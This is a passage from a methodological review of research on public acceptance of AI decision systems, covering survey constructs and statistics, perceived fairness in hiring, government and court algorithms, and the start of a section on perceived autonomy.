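The numbers reported for MEAAM cannot be right. The paper reports that all 13 predictors correlate positively with each other and have positive standardized coefficients. Together they must therefore explain at least as much variance as the sum of their squared coefficients. For operational adoption that sum is 1.70, or 170% of the variance, which is above the possible maximum of 100% and the reported 68%. For systemic adoption it is 1.27, against a reported 72%. The coefficients also rise by exactly 0.01 from each row of the table to the next. MEAAM clearly illustrates a model with only direct ethical paths, but its figures are not evidence of how much fairness or autonomy matters.

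Even if the figures were sound, the design would be a problem because the model has no construct for usefulness or cost. A diagnostic system that works equally well for all patients is both fairer and more useful than one that fails on some of them. If usefulness isn't in the model, its effect is attributed to fairness.

### Fairness as a forecast

People can also have a view on what AI will do to society without having one on any particular system. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) asked 3,915 Dutch adults how much they agreed that more automated decision-making in healthcare "will be fairer". The average answer was 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.51 for "helpful" and 4.82 for "risky".

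A respondent may give a low score on this question because she thinks automated decisions will be unfair, or fair but no fairer than a doctor's. She may also expect the software to be impartial but think that the hospitals that can afford it will be in rich areas. The question suits studies of societal acceptance, which concerns the spread of a technology, but its answers don't transfer to a particular tool.

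Westerbeek and colleagues treated expected fairness as an outcome to explain and did not use it to predict acceptance. Its best predictor was confidence that physicians can tell AI-generated content from human content (0.115), followed by use of chatbots for health questions (0.083) and familiarity with AI (0.081), but all three were weak. The researchers take confidence in physicians as a sign that people want a competent human to oversee the system. That is plausible, although spotting AI-written text is a different skill from overruling a bad diagnosis.

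### From survey questions to constructs

The testing follows the same steps wherever fairness is placed in the model. Suppose researchers survey 400 recent job applicants about the ranking tool to find out whether perceived fairness affects acceptance through perceived value. They start by writing several questions for each construct. For fairness, they might ask how far applicants agree that the tool gives people from all backgrounds the same chance, judges applicants on what matters for the job, and ranks similar applicants similarly. For perceived value, they would ask whether the tool is worthwhile, all things considered, and for acceptance, whether applicants would agree to an employer using it to rank them.

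They then check reliability. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is approximately

- alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three questions with an average correlation of 0.60 give an alpha of 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82, above researchers' usual minimum of 0.70. Huijts used three questions on procedural fairness, about whether the municipality had communicated openly, weighed everybody's interests carefully and granted the permit fairly. Their alpha was 0.85. Her three questions on distributive fairness covered whether the distribution of benefits and drawbacks was fair, whether it was a problem and whether it was avoidable. Their alpha was only 0.65, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.38. This isn't surprising, because a resident can think that a distribution is both unfair and unavoidable.

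Random error in the answers makes a construct look less influential than it is, because it multiplies the construct's correlations by the square root of its reliability. If both kinds of unfairness had a true correlation of 0.40 with anger, researchers would observe about 0.37 for procedural unfairness and 0.32 for distributive unfairness. Procedural unfairness may therefore have predicted anger better partly because Huijts had better questions for it. Structural equation modelling, which estimates the constructs and the paths between them together, can correct for this error, but only when each construct has several questions. Westerbeek and colleagues could not make this correction because they asked only one question about fairness.

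Researchers next check whether two constructs are distinct. One common test is the Fornell–Larcker criterion. Researchers estimate how strongly each question reflects its construct, which is called its loading, then square the loadings and average them. The square root of this average should be higher than the construct's correlation with any other construct. If the three fairness questions have loadings of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, the average of the squares is 0.64 and its square root is 0.80. A correlation of 0.30 between fairness and perceived value would pass easily, but a correlation of 0.81, which Alipanahzadeh and colleagues found between perceived benefit and trust in diagnostic AI, would fail.

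Constructs that researchers define separately sometimes turn out to be indistinguishable in survey answers. Amat-Lefort and colleagues started with cognitive empathy (the chatbot seems to understand a feeling), affective empathy (it seems to share the feeling) and anthropomorphism (it seems to have a mind). A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together, put all three into one group, and the researchers merged them into one construct, humanlikeness. The same could happen to fairness, accountability and respect for autonomy if respondents have one general impression of whether a system is decent.

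A statistical check also misses overlaps that researchers have written into a construct. Choung and colleagues' scale for human-like trust includes the statement that smart technologies are honest and do not abuse their advantage over users, which is already a judgment of ethical quality. If a questionnaire also had a scale for perceived ethical quality, some of the path from perceived ethical quality to trust would be due to the two scales measuring the same thing.

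### Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts

Once the constructs pass these checks, the researchers estimate the paths. If the path from fairness to perceived value is 0.30 and the path from perceived value to acceptance is 0.60, the indirect effect of fairness on acceptance is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

Suppose the data also show a direct path of 0.15 from fairness to acceptance. The total effect of fairness is then 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33, and slightly more than half of it, the 0.18, runs through perceived value. The rest may run through trust, or may arise because people object to unfair tools as such. A direct path clearly above zero is evidence against the strict form of VAM.

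The increase in explained variance can understate the effect of fairness. In this example, perceived value alone explains 41.6% of the variance in acceptance, and adding fairness raises this to 43.7%. The gain is only about two percentage points, even though the total effect of fairness is 0.33, because the perceived value score already captures most of that effect. Choung and colleagues calculated their extra 2% and 6% in a similar way, entering the ethical requirements last.

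The 0.18 is an estimate from 400 people, and another 400 would have given a different figure. Researchers usually estimate how much it would vary by bootstrapping. They draw 400 respondents at random from their own sample with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the indirect effect. After several thousand rounds, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The indirect effect is statistically significant if this range excludes zero, as it would if it ran from 0.11 to 0.26.

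Some researchers then revise the model by adding the changes that make sense from the software's list of those that would improve the fit most, such as an extra arrow between two constructs. Westerbeek and colleagues did this and reached a fit that is acceptable by the usual rules, though not good. One index was 0.911 (they considered values above 0.95 ideal) and the other was 0.074 (the ideal is below 0.05). Such changes partly fit chance patterns in one sample. Revising the model on half of the respondents and testing it on the other half is safer, and 3,915 people would have been more than enough for that.

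### Does trust lower perceived risk?

Many models assume that trust leads people to accept a technology by making them see less risk in it. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) tests this assumption with survey data from China. Between October 2024 and February 2025, interviewers visited households in all 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of the mainland and collected 10,294 valid responses. The main analysis covers the 6,617 people who gave an opinion on every key question.

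The researchers split trust into four parts. The first, a trusting stance, is a general willingness to rely on automated technology. The other three are beliefs that the technology is competent, that it is benevolent (it acts in people's interest) and that it has integrity (it keeps to principles such as honesty and fairness). Perceived benefit covered convenience, efficiency and cost. Perceived risk covered job losses, privacy, biased algorithms and wider ethical problems. To measure acceptance, the researchers asked respondents to rate eleven applications, of which they liked household robots best and virtual companions least. The estimates below hold the other kinds of trust and people's understanding of AI constant.

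| Kind of trust | To perceived benefit | To perceived risk | To acceptance, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting stance | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| Competence | 0.134 | 0.017 (not significant) | 0.048 |
| Benevolence | 0.028 | −0.198 | 0.024 |
| Integrity | 0.156 | −0.019 (not significant) | 0.056 |

Only the belief that AI means well was associated with lower perceived risk. People with a trusting stance saw slightly more risk, and belief in AI's competence or integrity had no clear association with perceived risk. So the general assumption that trust lowers perceived risk is wrong for this sample, or at least much too broad.

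Of the four parts of trust, integrity comes closest to perceived ethical quality. It also had the strongest link to perceived benefit, which was the strongest predictor of acceptance (0.300). The indirect effect of integrity through benefit was 0.156 × 0.300 = 0.047 (bootstrapped range 0.039 to 0.055), and its direct effect was 0.056. So people who thought that AI keeps to principles accepted it more, partly because they expected more benefit from it and hardly at all because they feared it less.

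Higher perceived risk went with slightly higher acceptance (0.055). Believing that AI is benevolent therefore raises acceptance by 0.008 through higher perceived benefit but lowers it by 0.011 through lower perceived risk, so the two effects roughly cancel. If these results were read as cause and effect, they would strangely imply that reassuring people about the dangers of AI makes them accept it less.

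The researchers suggest that people interested in AI notice both its advantages and its dangers, a combination the researchers call vigilant trust. They also suggest that benefits may outweigh risks in people's minds, or that people in a country where AI spreads quickly with official support come to see risk as a normal part of progress. All three explanations are reasonable, but the survey had no questions on vigilance, so vigilant trust is an interpretation of the coefficients, as the researchers acknowledge.

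Another, more mundane explanation is that the risk questions were mostly about social issues such as jobs and privacy, while the acceptance questions were about particular products. Someone who expects AI to put many people out of work can still want a robot that cleans floors.

### Other explanations for the same answers

Each respondent answered the questions about trust, risk and acceptance in a single interview, as in nearly every test of fairness in acceptance models. Anything that affects a person's answers in general will therefore make them correlate. For example, some respondents tend to choose high numbers or agree with statements regardless of their content. If this habit correlated at 0.33 with both the risk and acceptance scores, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11 between them, which is the correlation between perceived risk and acceptance in the Chinese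 survey.

This doesn't prove that the habit explains the result, but the researchers' check could not have ruled it out. They used Harman's test, which indicates a problem if a single factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 21.5%, but a habit needs to account for only 11% of each score to produce a correlation of 0.11. Harman's test can detect a questionnaire in which people gave almost the same answer to everything, but it is little use when the effects in question are as small as 0.055.

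A general liking for AI causes the same problem on a larger scale. In the job applicant example, the total effect of fairness on acceptance was 0.33. If liking correlated at 0.55 with the fairness score and at 0.60 with the acceptance score, it would produce the whole effect (0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33) even if fairness influenced nobody's acceptance.

The wording of the questions can also create correlations. In *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research* (2017), David Gefen and Kai Larsen measured how closely related the words in TAM's questions are, based on how they occur together in newspaper articles unrelated to technology acceptance. They could reconstruct much of TAM from this alone, without any survey answers. Real answers fitted the model better, so TAM surveys do measure more than the similarity of words. But some of the model's well-known stability may come from how closely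 "useful", "easy" and "intend to use" are related in ordinary speech. The problem is probably worse for constructs such as fairness, trust and integrity, since some of these words are used to define the others.

The correlations also don't establish the direction of the effects. In the example, they are 0.30 between fairness and perceived value, 0.645 between perceived value and acceptance, and 0.33 between fairness and acceptance. If the model is reversed, so that acceptance affects perceived value and both affect fairness, the paths become 0.645 from acceptance to perceived value, 0.15 from perceived value to fairness, and 0.23 from acceptance to fairness directly. The reversed model reproduces the three correlations exactly as well as the original does. In the reversed model, applicants who like the idea of the tool find it worthwhile and then call it fair because they like it.

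Researchers cannot use measures of fit to choose between the two versions, because both are saturated. A saturated model has a path between every pair of constructs and fits any data perfectly. The Chinese analysis also used one. Published studies differ on the direction of the path between trust and perceived risk. In Alipanahzadeh and colleagues' model, perceived risk lowers trust, whereas in *Beyond Risk Reduction* benevolent trust lowers perceived risk. Each set of data is compatible with either order.

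Many of these studies recruit whoever is easy to reach, such as students or members of a mailing list, which distorts averages and can distort the estimated paths as well. Like the survey on AI coaching, Amat-Lefort and colleagues' study covered only people who already used the technology, so it probably missed those who had given up on a chatbot because they found it prejudiced. If so, the true effect of bias on use is stronger than the estimated −0.180. Even the Chinese survey, which chose its respondents at random within strata, dropped more than a third of them from its main analysis for answering "do not know". Of those who remained, 89.5% had at least a high school degree, so the findings may not hold for people with less schooling.

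### What better designs can achieve

The easiest remedies involve the questionnaire. Researchers can avoid repeating words across constructs, mix positively and negatively worded statements so that a habit of agreeing cancels out, and measure people's overall liking of a technology to see how much it explains their other answers. Gefen and Larsen propose controlling statistically for how similar the wording is. Negative wording, however, confuses some respondents. In the Chinese survey, two questions on competence, one of them reversed, correlated at only 0.13, and the researchers had to drop the reversed one.

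Researchers can also take the outcome from another source, such as the provider's records. In the chatbot survey, "actual use" was respondents' own estimate of how often they used a chatbot. If it came from records instead, a person's mood or habit of ticking high numbers could no longer affect both the predictor and the outcome. This isn't possible for delegation, since a job applicant has no usage to record.

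Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether perceived fairness comes before acceptance. Researchers could ask the 400 applicants about both in January and again in June. Among people with the same acceptance score in January, they would check whether those who had found the tool fairer accepted it more in June. They would also run the reverse comparison. If January fairness predicted June acceptance at 0.20 and January acceptance predicted June fairness at 0.05, this would favour the theory that fairness comes first. Xu, Kee and colleagues, in *Examining the Diffusion of Innovations from a Dynamic, Differential-Effects Perspective*, used three survey waves to follow employees' adoption of AI, and Westerbeek and colleagues' data are the first of six planned waves.

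*A new study highlights policies and strategies for leveraging social networks* (University of Florida, 2025) describes a longitudinal study by Fanjue Liu, Lee LaPlaca, Chris DeFelice and Seungahn Nah, who extended TAM by adding AI ethics as the link between social influence and acceptance. They found that other people continually shape a person's view of AI ethics, which in turn affects that person's acceptance of AI.

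Repeated surveys give better evidence on the order of events than a single survey can, but changes in perceived fairness are still hard to interpret. If friends and colleagues can persuade someone that AI is ethical, a rising score may mean that the technology has improved or only that opinion around that person has shifted. Repeated surveys also don't rule out outside causes. A scandal in March could make applicants see an AI tool as less fair at once and accept it less a few months later, making it look as though the first change had caused the second.

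Only an experiment controls for causes that nobody thought to measure. Researchers could tell a random half of the applicants that an independent audit had found the tool equally accurate for all groups, and tell the other half that it had found large differences. Because chance alone decides who reads what, a large difference in acceptance between the halves would mean that information about fairness changes acceptance, at least in a survey and on the day it is taken.

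The researchers still wouldn't know for certain how much of the change came through perceived value. They assigned the audit result at random, but the applicants formed their own view of the tool's worth, and something else may have influenced both that view and their acceptance. The split of 0.33 into 0.18 and 0.15 would still depend on the assumption that nothing did. To weaken this assumption, the researchers would need a second experiment that changed the tool's value but not its fairness, for instance by varying how quickly applicants get an answer.

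## Perceived fairness

An applicant who calls a ranking tool unfair may mean that the wrong people got interviews, that nobody listened when she pointed out a mistake, or that the rejection email was curt and gave no reason. Most acceptance models combine these complaints into a single fairness score. Psychologists who study justice in organisations treat them separately, because people can object to a decision on one of these grounds but not the others.

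### Outcomes, procedures and treatment

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) lists three norms by which people judge distributive fairness, or who gets what: equity (people get what their contribution deserves), equality and need. For procedural fairness, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that a procedure should be consistent, accurate, unbiased and correctable, and should represent the people it affects. Many researchers add voice, the chance to argue one's own case. Interactional fairness concerns whether the decision-maker treats people with respect and gives them an explanation.

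| Part | What the applicant asks | A complaint about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Did the right people get interviews? | "Someone with half my experience got one." |
| Procedural | Was the ranking done properly? | "It misread my CV and there's no way to appeal." |
| Interpersonal | Did they treat me with respect? | "The email got my name wrong." |
| Informational | Did they explain the decision? | "They only said that others were a better match." |

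The parts of perceived fairness can affect each other. *Rejected by an AI?* summarises earlier research on rejection letters, which found that applicants react better when the letter explains why the successful candidate was more qualified. They are then less likely to imagine how they could have got the job. So an explanation can make the outcome itself seem fairer.

The parts of perceived fairness can also have different consequences. Among the Dutch residents, anger followed procedural unfairness more closely, while fear followed distributive unfairness. A questionnaire therefore has to specify what respondents are judging. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, participants read about an AI system that checks judges and loan managers for prejudice. Separate statements covered whether it is fair to use AI for this purpose and whether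 the AI's recommendation to investigate was fair. Someone could easily accept the use of AI but consider its recommendation unfair.

### Statistical fairness

Computer scientists usually treat fairness as a property of the decisions, and they can calculate it from records without asking anyone's opinion. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets a favourable decision. Equalized odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of a favourable decision whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds among unqualified people.

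Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, 500 from the north of a town and 500 from the poorer south, and that 200 northerners and 100 southerners are qualified. A ranking tool selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants from each side for interview, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it selects 160 + 30 = 190 northerners (38%) and 80 + 40 = 120 southerners (24%), so it fails demographic parity. When different shares of the two groups are qualified, no tool that does better than chance can satisfy both measures.

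Each of the 40 qualified northerners whom the tool rejected had the same chance as a qualified southerner. But the employer gave them no reasons and will not let anyone check the results, so they may reasonably call the procedure unfair. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hiring system recommends every group at the same rate but applicants cannot correct its results.

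A system can also fail the statistical test and still seem fair. Suppose that another tool selects 80% of qualified northerners but only 60% of qualified southerners. Each rejected applicant gets a polite, specific explanation and can ask a person to review the decision. Applicants see only their own results, so they can't detect the difference in rates. The southerners might give this tool a high fairness score, and only an audit would reveal the gap.

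Lindermayr and colleagues attribute the gap between formal and perceived fairness to people's mental models, their ideas about how a system works, which are often incomplete or wrong. They argue that a fair system should pass both a formal check and the judgment of the people it affects. Their framework is still at an early, theoretical stage. It also has to account for cases where people understand the system well and their judgment still differs from the formal check.

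*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) suggests how this could happen. Participants rated neutral algorithms that ignore group membership, "affirmative" ones that favour historically disadvantaged groups, and discriminatory ones that favour privileged groups. The neutral algorithms scored 1.99 points higher on fairness than the affirmative ones and 2.24 points higher than the discriminatory ones. The 0.25-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The employer in the example could reach demographic parity by selecting 70 more southerners, of whom at most 20 would be qualified. That would satisfy one statistical measure of fairness, but many people would probably see the tool as less fair.

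### Does a fair procedure just mean a good result?

People may also call a procedure fair because it gave them what they wanted. Experimenters can test this by handing out results at random.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) studied perceived fairness among 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants believed that an algorithm was checking their work history to decide whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks, but the outcome was random. Before the decision, each participant read a description of the algorithm and a table of its error rates. Half saw nearly equal rates for all groups, and the other half saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.

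Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness on six questions with answers from 1 to 7. Those who failed gave it a rating 1.04 points lower than those who passed, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Unequal error rates across groups lowered the rating by 0.41 points, so a person's own result had about two and a half times as much effect as group bias. Neither publishing details of the algorithm nor having staff review each decision significantly changed the rating.

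Participants who expected to fail also gave the algorithm lower ratings if they failed than if they passed. This is evidence against the explanation that the lower ratings came from good workers who, having failed, had some reason to think the algorithm was inaccurate. It does not rule that explanation out, because the researchers asked participants what they thought the algorithm would decide, not what they thought they deserved.

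Two newer experiments from a German university confirm that the outcome people receive affects how fair they find a decision. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 German adults told a supposed AI system which work tasks, working hours, allotment garden and kindergarten place they preferred. The system gave them their choice in two of the four cases, selected at random. Getting their choice raised their ratings of both distributive and procedural fairness, although the procedure was the same. The evidence for both effects was overwhelming.

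The researchers also varied what participants learned about the procedure. Some got no explanation, some a short list of the factors considered, and some a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The researchers found strong evidence that the type of explanation made no difference to any rating, although they had expected the short list to work best, particularly after a bad result.

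The second experiment, by Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), took place in real university courses. Lecturers used the same simple matching algorithm throughout to assign presentation and project topics to 329 students based on the students' preferences. They told some classes that an AI had assigned the topics. They told others that they had done it themselves, and paused for two or three minutes in those classes to make this believable. They also told some classes that the process was fair.

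Neither kind of information had any effect. Average fairness ratings were between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5 in all four groups, and the data were about five times as likely if the decision-maker made no difference than if it did. Students who liked their topic gave better ratings on everything, including how respectfully they were treated. The evidence for this link is weaker than in the other two experiments, because the students rated how much they liked their topic in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have raised both ratings.

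People still care about procedure. One way to isolate its effect is to give everyone an unwelcome result, so that the result cannot explain differences in their judgments. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), all 181 participants saw policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used an interactive display showing predicted support for the policies and other people's personal experiences of the issues considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. The study is small, though, and concerns public policy, where people may accept an unwelcome decision more readily than when they apply for a job.

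### Judging a system before it decides

Three large survey experiments isolated the procedure in another way, by asking people about a system before it had decided anything about them.

Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,460 American adults on MTurk in June 2019. Each respondent read about one of two algorithms. One helps a local agency assess whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect, and the other helps a court predict whether a defendant will turn up for trial if released without bail. Each text had four versions. Three gave the algorithm a different flaw: it was biased, the officials who used it could not see how it reached its recommendations, or it left people with less human contact. The fourth mentioned no flaw. Respondents then rated the government's use of the algorithm on scales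 from −10 to 10. The figures below show how much each flaw lowered the average rating.

| Flaw | Feelings about its use | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Loss of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 (not significant) | −0.73 (not significant) |

Bias lowered the ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and lack of transparency by about a fifth. The effects were similar for children and defendants, and for liberals and conservatives, although conservatives were more favourable to the algorithms overall. Respondents objected to the flaws even when they did not expect to be much affected. This qualifies the finding of the MTurk experiment on Master status. People care about bias against others, but once they have a result of their own, it matters more to them.

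The experiment told respondents that the algorithm was biased, in language modelled on news reports, but a defendant would seldom know this. It compared responses to the algorithm with and without a stated flaw, so the results do not show whether respondents would have preferred a human official.

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to the choice. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK compared pairs of partly automated systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. They chose the system they preferred in each pair, which was the measure of acceptance, and rated the fairness of both from 1 to 7.

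The table shows the effects for visas and for the version of the parking task in which officials had little discretion. An acceptance effect of 0.18 means that the feature made respondents 18 percentage points more likely to choose the system. The fairness effects come from a different kind of question, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns.

| Change in the system | Visas: acceptance | Visas: fairness | Parking: acceptance | Parking: fairness |
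|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct, not 80% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| No appeal | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Highest cost (visas £1,000, parking £100), not £10 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not 0% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Accuracy, appeals, transparency and low cost increased acceptance and perceived fairness. Human involvement did little to increase either, and it did not make up for other defects, except possibly high parking costs.

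Of the features, cost best separates acceptance from perceived fairness. For visas, the highest cost lowered acceptance slightly more than high accuracy raised it, but lowered perceived fairness only about half as much. Losing the option to appeal mattered about half as much as accuracy for both outcomes. Respondents could evidently consider an expensive system fair and still not want it. This supports treating perceived fairness and acceptance as different constructs, and a survey that asks about each system once cannot support that distinction nearly as well.

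*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 people looking for work in the United States each made eight choices between two hiring systems that might evaluate them. The systems varied in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they included an explanation, the option of a human evaluator from the start, an appeal to a human after rejection, and an independent bias audit.

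| Change in the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, not AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through, not AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 |

The researchers wanted to know why applicants value an appeal. If applicants value it only as a way to correct mistakes, it should be worth more when the system makes more of them. Before looking at the data, the researchers decided to treat a change of less than 0.05 between the lowest and highest error rates as negligible. The value of an appeal changed by less than 0.03, so it was worth about as much when the system wrongly rejected one in ten qualified applicants as when it rejected three in ten.

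This fits the theory that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect, but doesn't prove it. Applicants may doubt that appeals work well in a system that makes so many errors, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests. The survey also presented all these features as having no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail.

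### Which older findings still hold

The newer experiments support several of the older findings. People still penalise bias, rating discriminatory algorithms 1.09 points lower on fairness and 0.92 points lower on trust than the control condition in the 2025 study of laypeople's attitudes. Appeals and accuracy, which British respondents valued in 2019, also matter to American job seekers in 2026. Two German experiments have reproduced the strong effect of a person's own result.

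Human involvement had a much larger effect in the American hiring experiment (about 0.27) than in the British one (at most 0.04). The wording probably explains much of the gap. In all of the British systems, an administrator processed the application, and only the algorithm's percentage share of the decision changed. It is hard to picture what an official who makes 25% of a decision does. The American respondents chose between a system in which the AI "decides alone" and one in which a human decides, which is a much clearer contrast. They were also choosing how an employer would judge them, while the British respondents were considering visas for foreigners and parking permits.

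The evidence on explanations is the least consistent. Job seekers want them, and lack of transparency lowered ratings in both government experiments. But explanations had no effect in the German allocation experiment, and openness about the algorithm had none in the experiment on Master status. Timing may explain the difference. Transparency mattered when people were judging a system in general, but not when they had just learned how it had treated them, perhaps because the result then outweighed other considerations. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but asking the same people before and after a decision would be an easy way to test this.

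### Fairness as part of the value of a public service

These experiments tested whether fairness changes acceptance, but not whether it does so through perceived value. Wang, Teo and Janssen (2021) come closer to testing this in *Public and private value creation using artificial intelligence*. In 2018 they surveyed 492 users of "Tax Baby", a humanoid voice robot in Chinese tax offices that answers questions, checks invoices and leads visitors to the right counter. Like VAM, their model includes usefulness, enjoyment and a single overall judgment of the service's perceived value, but it has procedural justice and trust in government in place of sacrifices.

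The path coefficients to perceived value were 0.30 for enjoyment, 0.21 for usefulness, 0.15 for procedural justice and 0.08 for trust in government. Together these four factors explained 38% of the variance. Among users who found the service equally useful and enjoyable, those who thought the robot's procedures were fair saw more value in it, but the effect was half that of enjoyment.

Fairness may have had a small weight because little was at stake. Tax Baby gives information and handles routine tasks, and it sends difficult cases to a human. The result would probably be different if a tax office used AI to decide whom to investigate for fraud. The estimated effects of using the robot also look doubtful. The paths from use to the four perceptions are between 0.11 and 0.34, but the corresponding correlations are between 0.61 and 0.67. Since use is the only main construct in the model that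 predicts these perceptions, the two sets of figures should be much closer.

The researchers expected users to see the robot as fair because it gives everyone the same answers and, unlike a human tax adviser, cannot take bribes. Its fairness score therefore probably depends on what users think of the officials it partly replaces.

### AI compared with human deciders

On average, people see human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones, at least at work. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of justice, fairness and trust, and with less interest in working for the organisation, although the size of the effect depended on the conditions.

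*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* compared judges who relied on their expertise, on AI, or on both. Judges who relied on expertise had the highest average procedural justice score (3.44), followed by those who used both (3.35) and those who relied on AI (3.21). The gap between expertise and AI was 0.23 points, a little over 0.4 standard deviations, and using both closed about 60% of it.

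The preference for humans has many exceptions, however. The 2026 article on course topics lists several from earlier research. Students in a 2020 study rated algorithmic university admissions as fairer than a human committee in both procedure and outcome, although students in a 2025 study thought professors were fairer graders than AI. A 2021 study suggests that people see AI as fairer when their own social group isn't represented among the human decision-makers. In the German allocation experiment, participants rated the AI as fairer on tasks they considered more mechanical.

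*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants that compared reactions to good and bad news. Participants thought unfavorable decisions were fairer, and reacted less negatively to them, when they came from an AI rather than a human. They saw the AI as unemotional, so a rejection from it was presumably less likely to seem like prejudice or personal dislike. Reminding them that AI can be biased too reduced the difference. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from the belief that it is impartial, which may be false.

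Human bias also appears in the British conjoint experiment, in a third task where officials had a lot of discretion and awarded parking permits according to need. Respondents seemed to prefer systems in which officials made only 25% of the decision. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* takes this as evidence that people favour AI where officials have too much discretion. That may well be true, but the experiment only weakly supports it. Moving from 0% to 25% human involvement raised the chance of choosing a system by 0.04, which was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the effects of 50% and 75% were only 0.01.

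Many organisations let an algorithm advise and a person decide, hoping to get the advantages of both. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, who judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final word, the human–AI fairness gap disappeared among white and conservative participants and shrank among Black liberals. This happened even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

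A court could raise its perceived fairness score by having a judge glance at and sign every algorithmic recommendation, even though defendants would get almost exactly the decisions the algorithm would have made alone. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that the reviewer's profile also affected perceived fairness, because it changed how able and honest the reviewer seemed. A questionnaire that measures only perceived fairness therefore cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who merely looks competent.

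## Perceived autonomy

A judge's approval may make an algorithm's recommendation seem fairer, but it gives the defendant no more say. Questions about autonomy include how much say people have, how much they want, and whether it changes their acceptance of AI. Survey answers on autonomy are hard to interpret because researchers use the word in two different senses.

### The person's autonomy and the machine's

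A person has autonomy when she makes her own decisions for her own reasons. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it carries out a task without waiting for a human. A more autonomous machine can reduce a person's autonomy, as when an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user) answers an email the user wanted to write herself. It can also increase that autonomy, as when a driverless car lets a blind man go out without asking his daughter for a lift.

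Researchers do not always separate the autonomy of AI systems from the autonomy of their users. Biały and colleagues list perceived autonomy among the technical features of AI systems, next to human-likeness. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, call AI agents autonomous technologies, but also report that some of the 11 practitioners they interviewed justified their choices by appealing to "user autonomy". These users were business customers, so an employer's freedom to set up a scheduling agent as it likes could reduce its workers' freedom. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) reviews 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 and finds that researchers treat autonomy and agency as umbrella terms.

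Confusing the user's autonomy with the machine's matters because the machine's autonomy can put people off. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous raised the perceived threat of AI more than describing it as sentient did. Some respondents who agree with a questionnaire item such as "this system offers a high degree of autonomy" will therefore be praising the system, while others will be expressing alarm.

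Some questions measure autonomy only by comparing the human with the AI, so a higher rating for one means a lower rating for the other. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about a team that assesses loan applications and used a slider from 0 (the employee) to 100 (the AI) to show which member had "more independence in deciding things". A rating of 50 would fit both a team whose members each decide half of the cases alone and a team whose members must clear every case with a manager.

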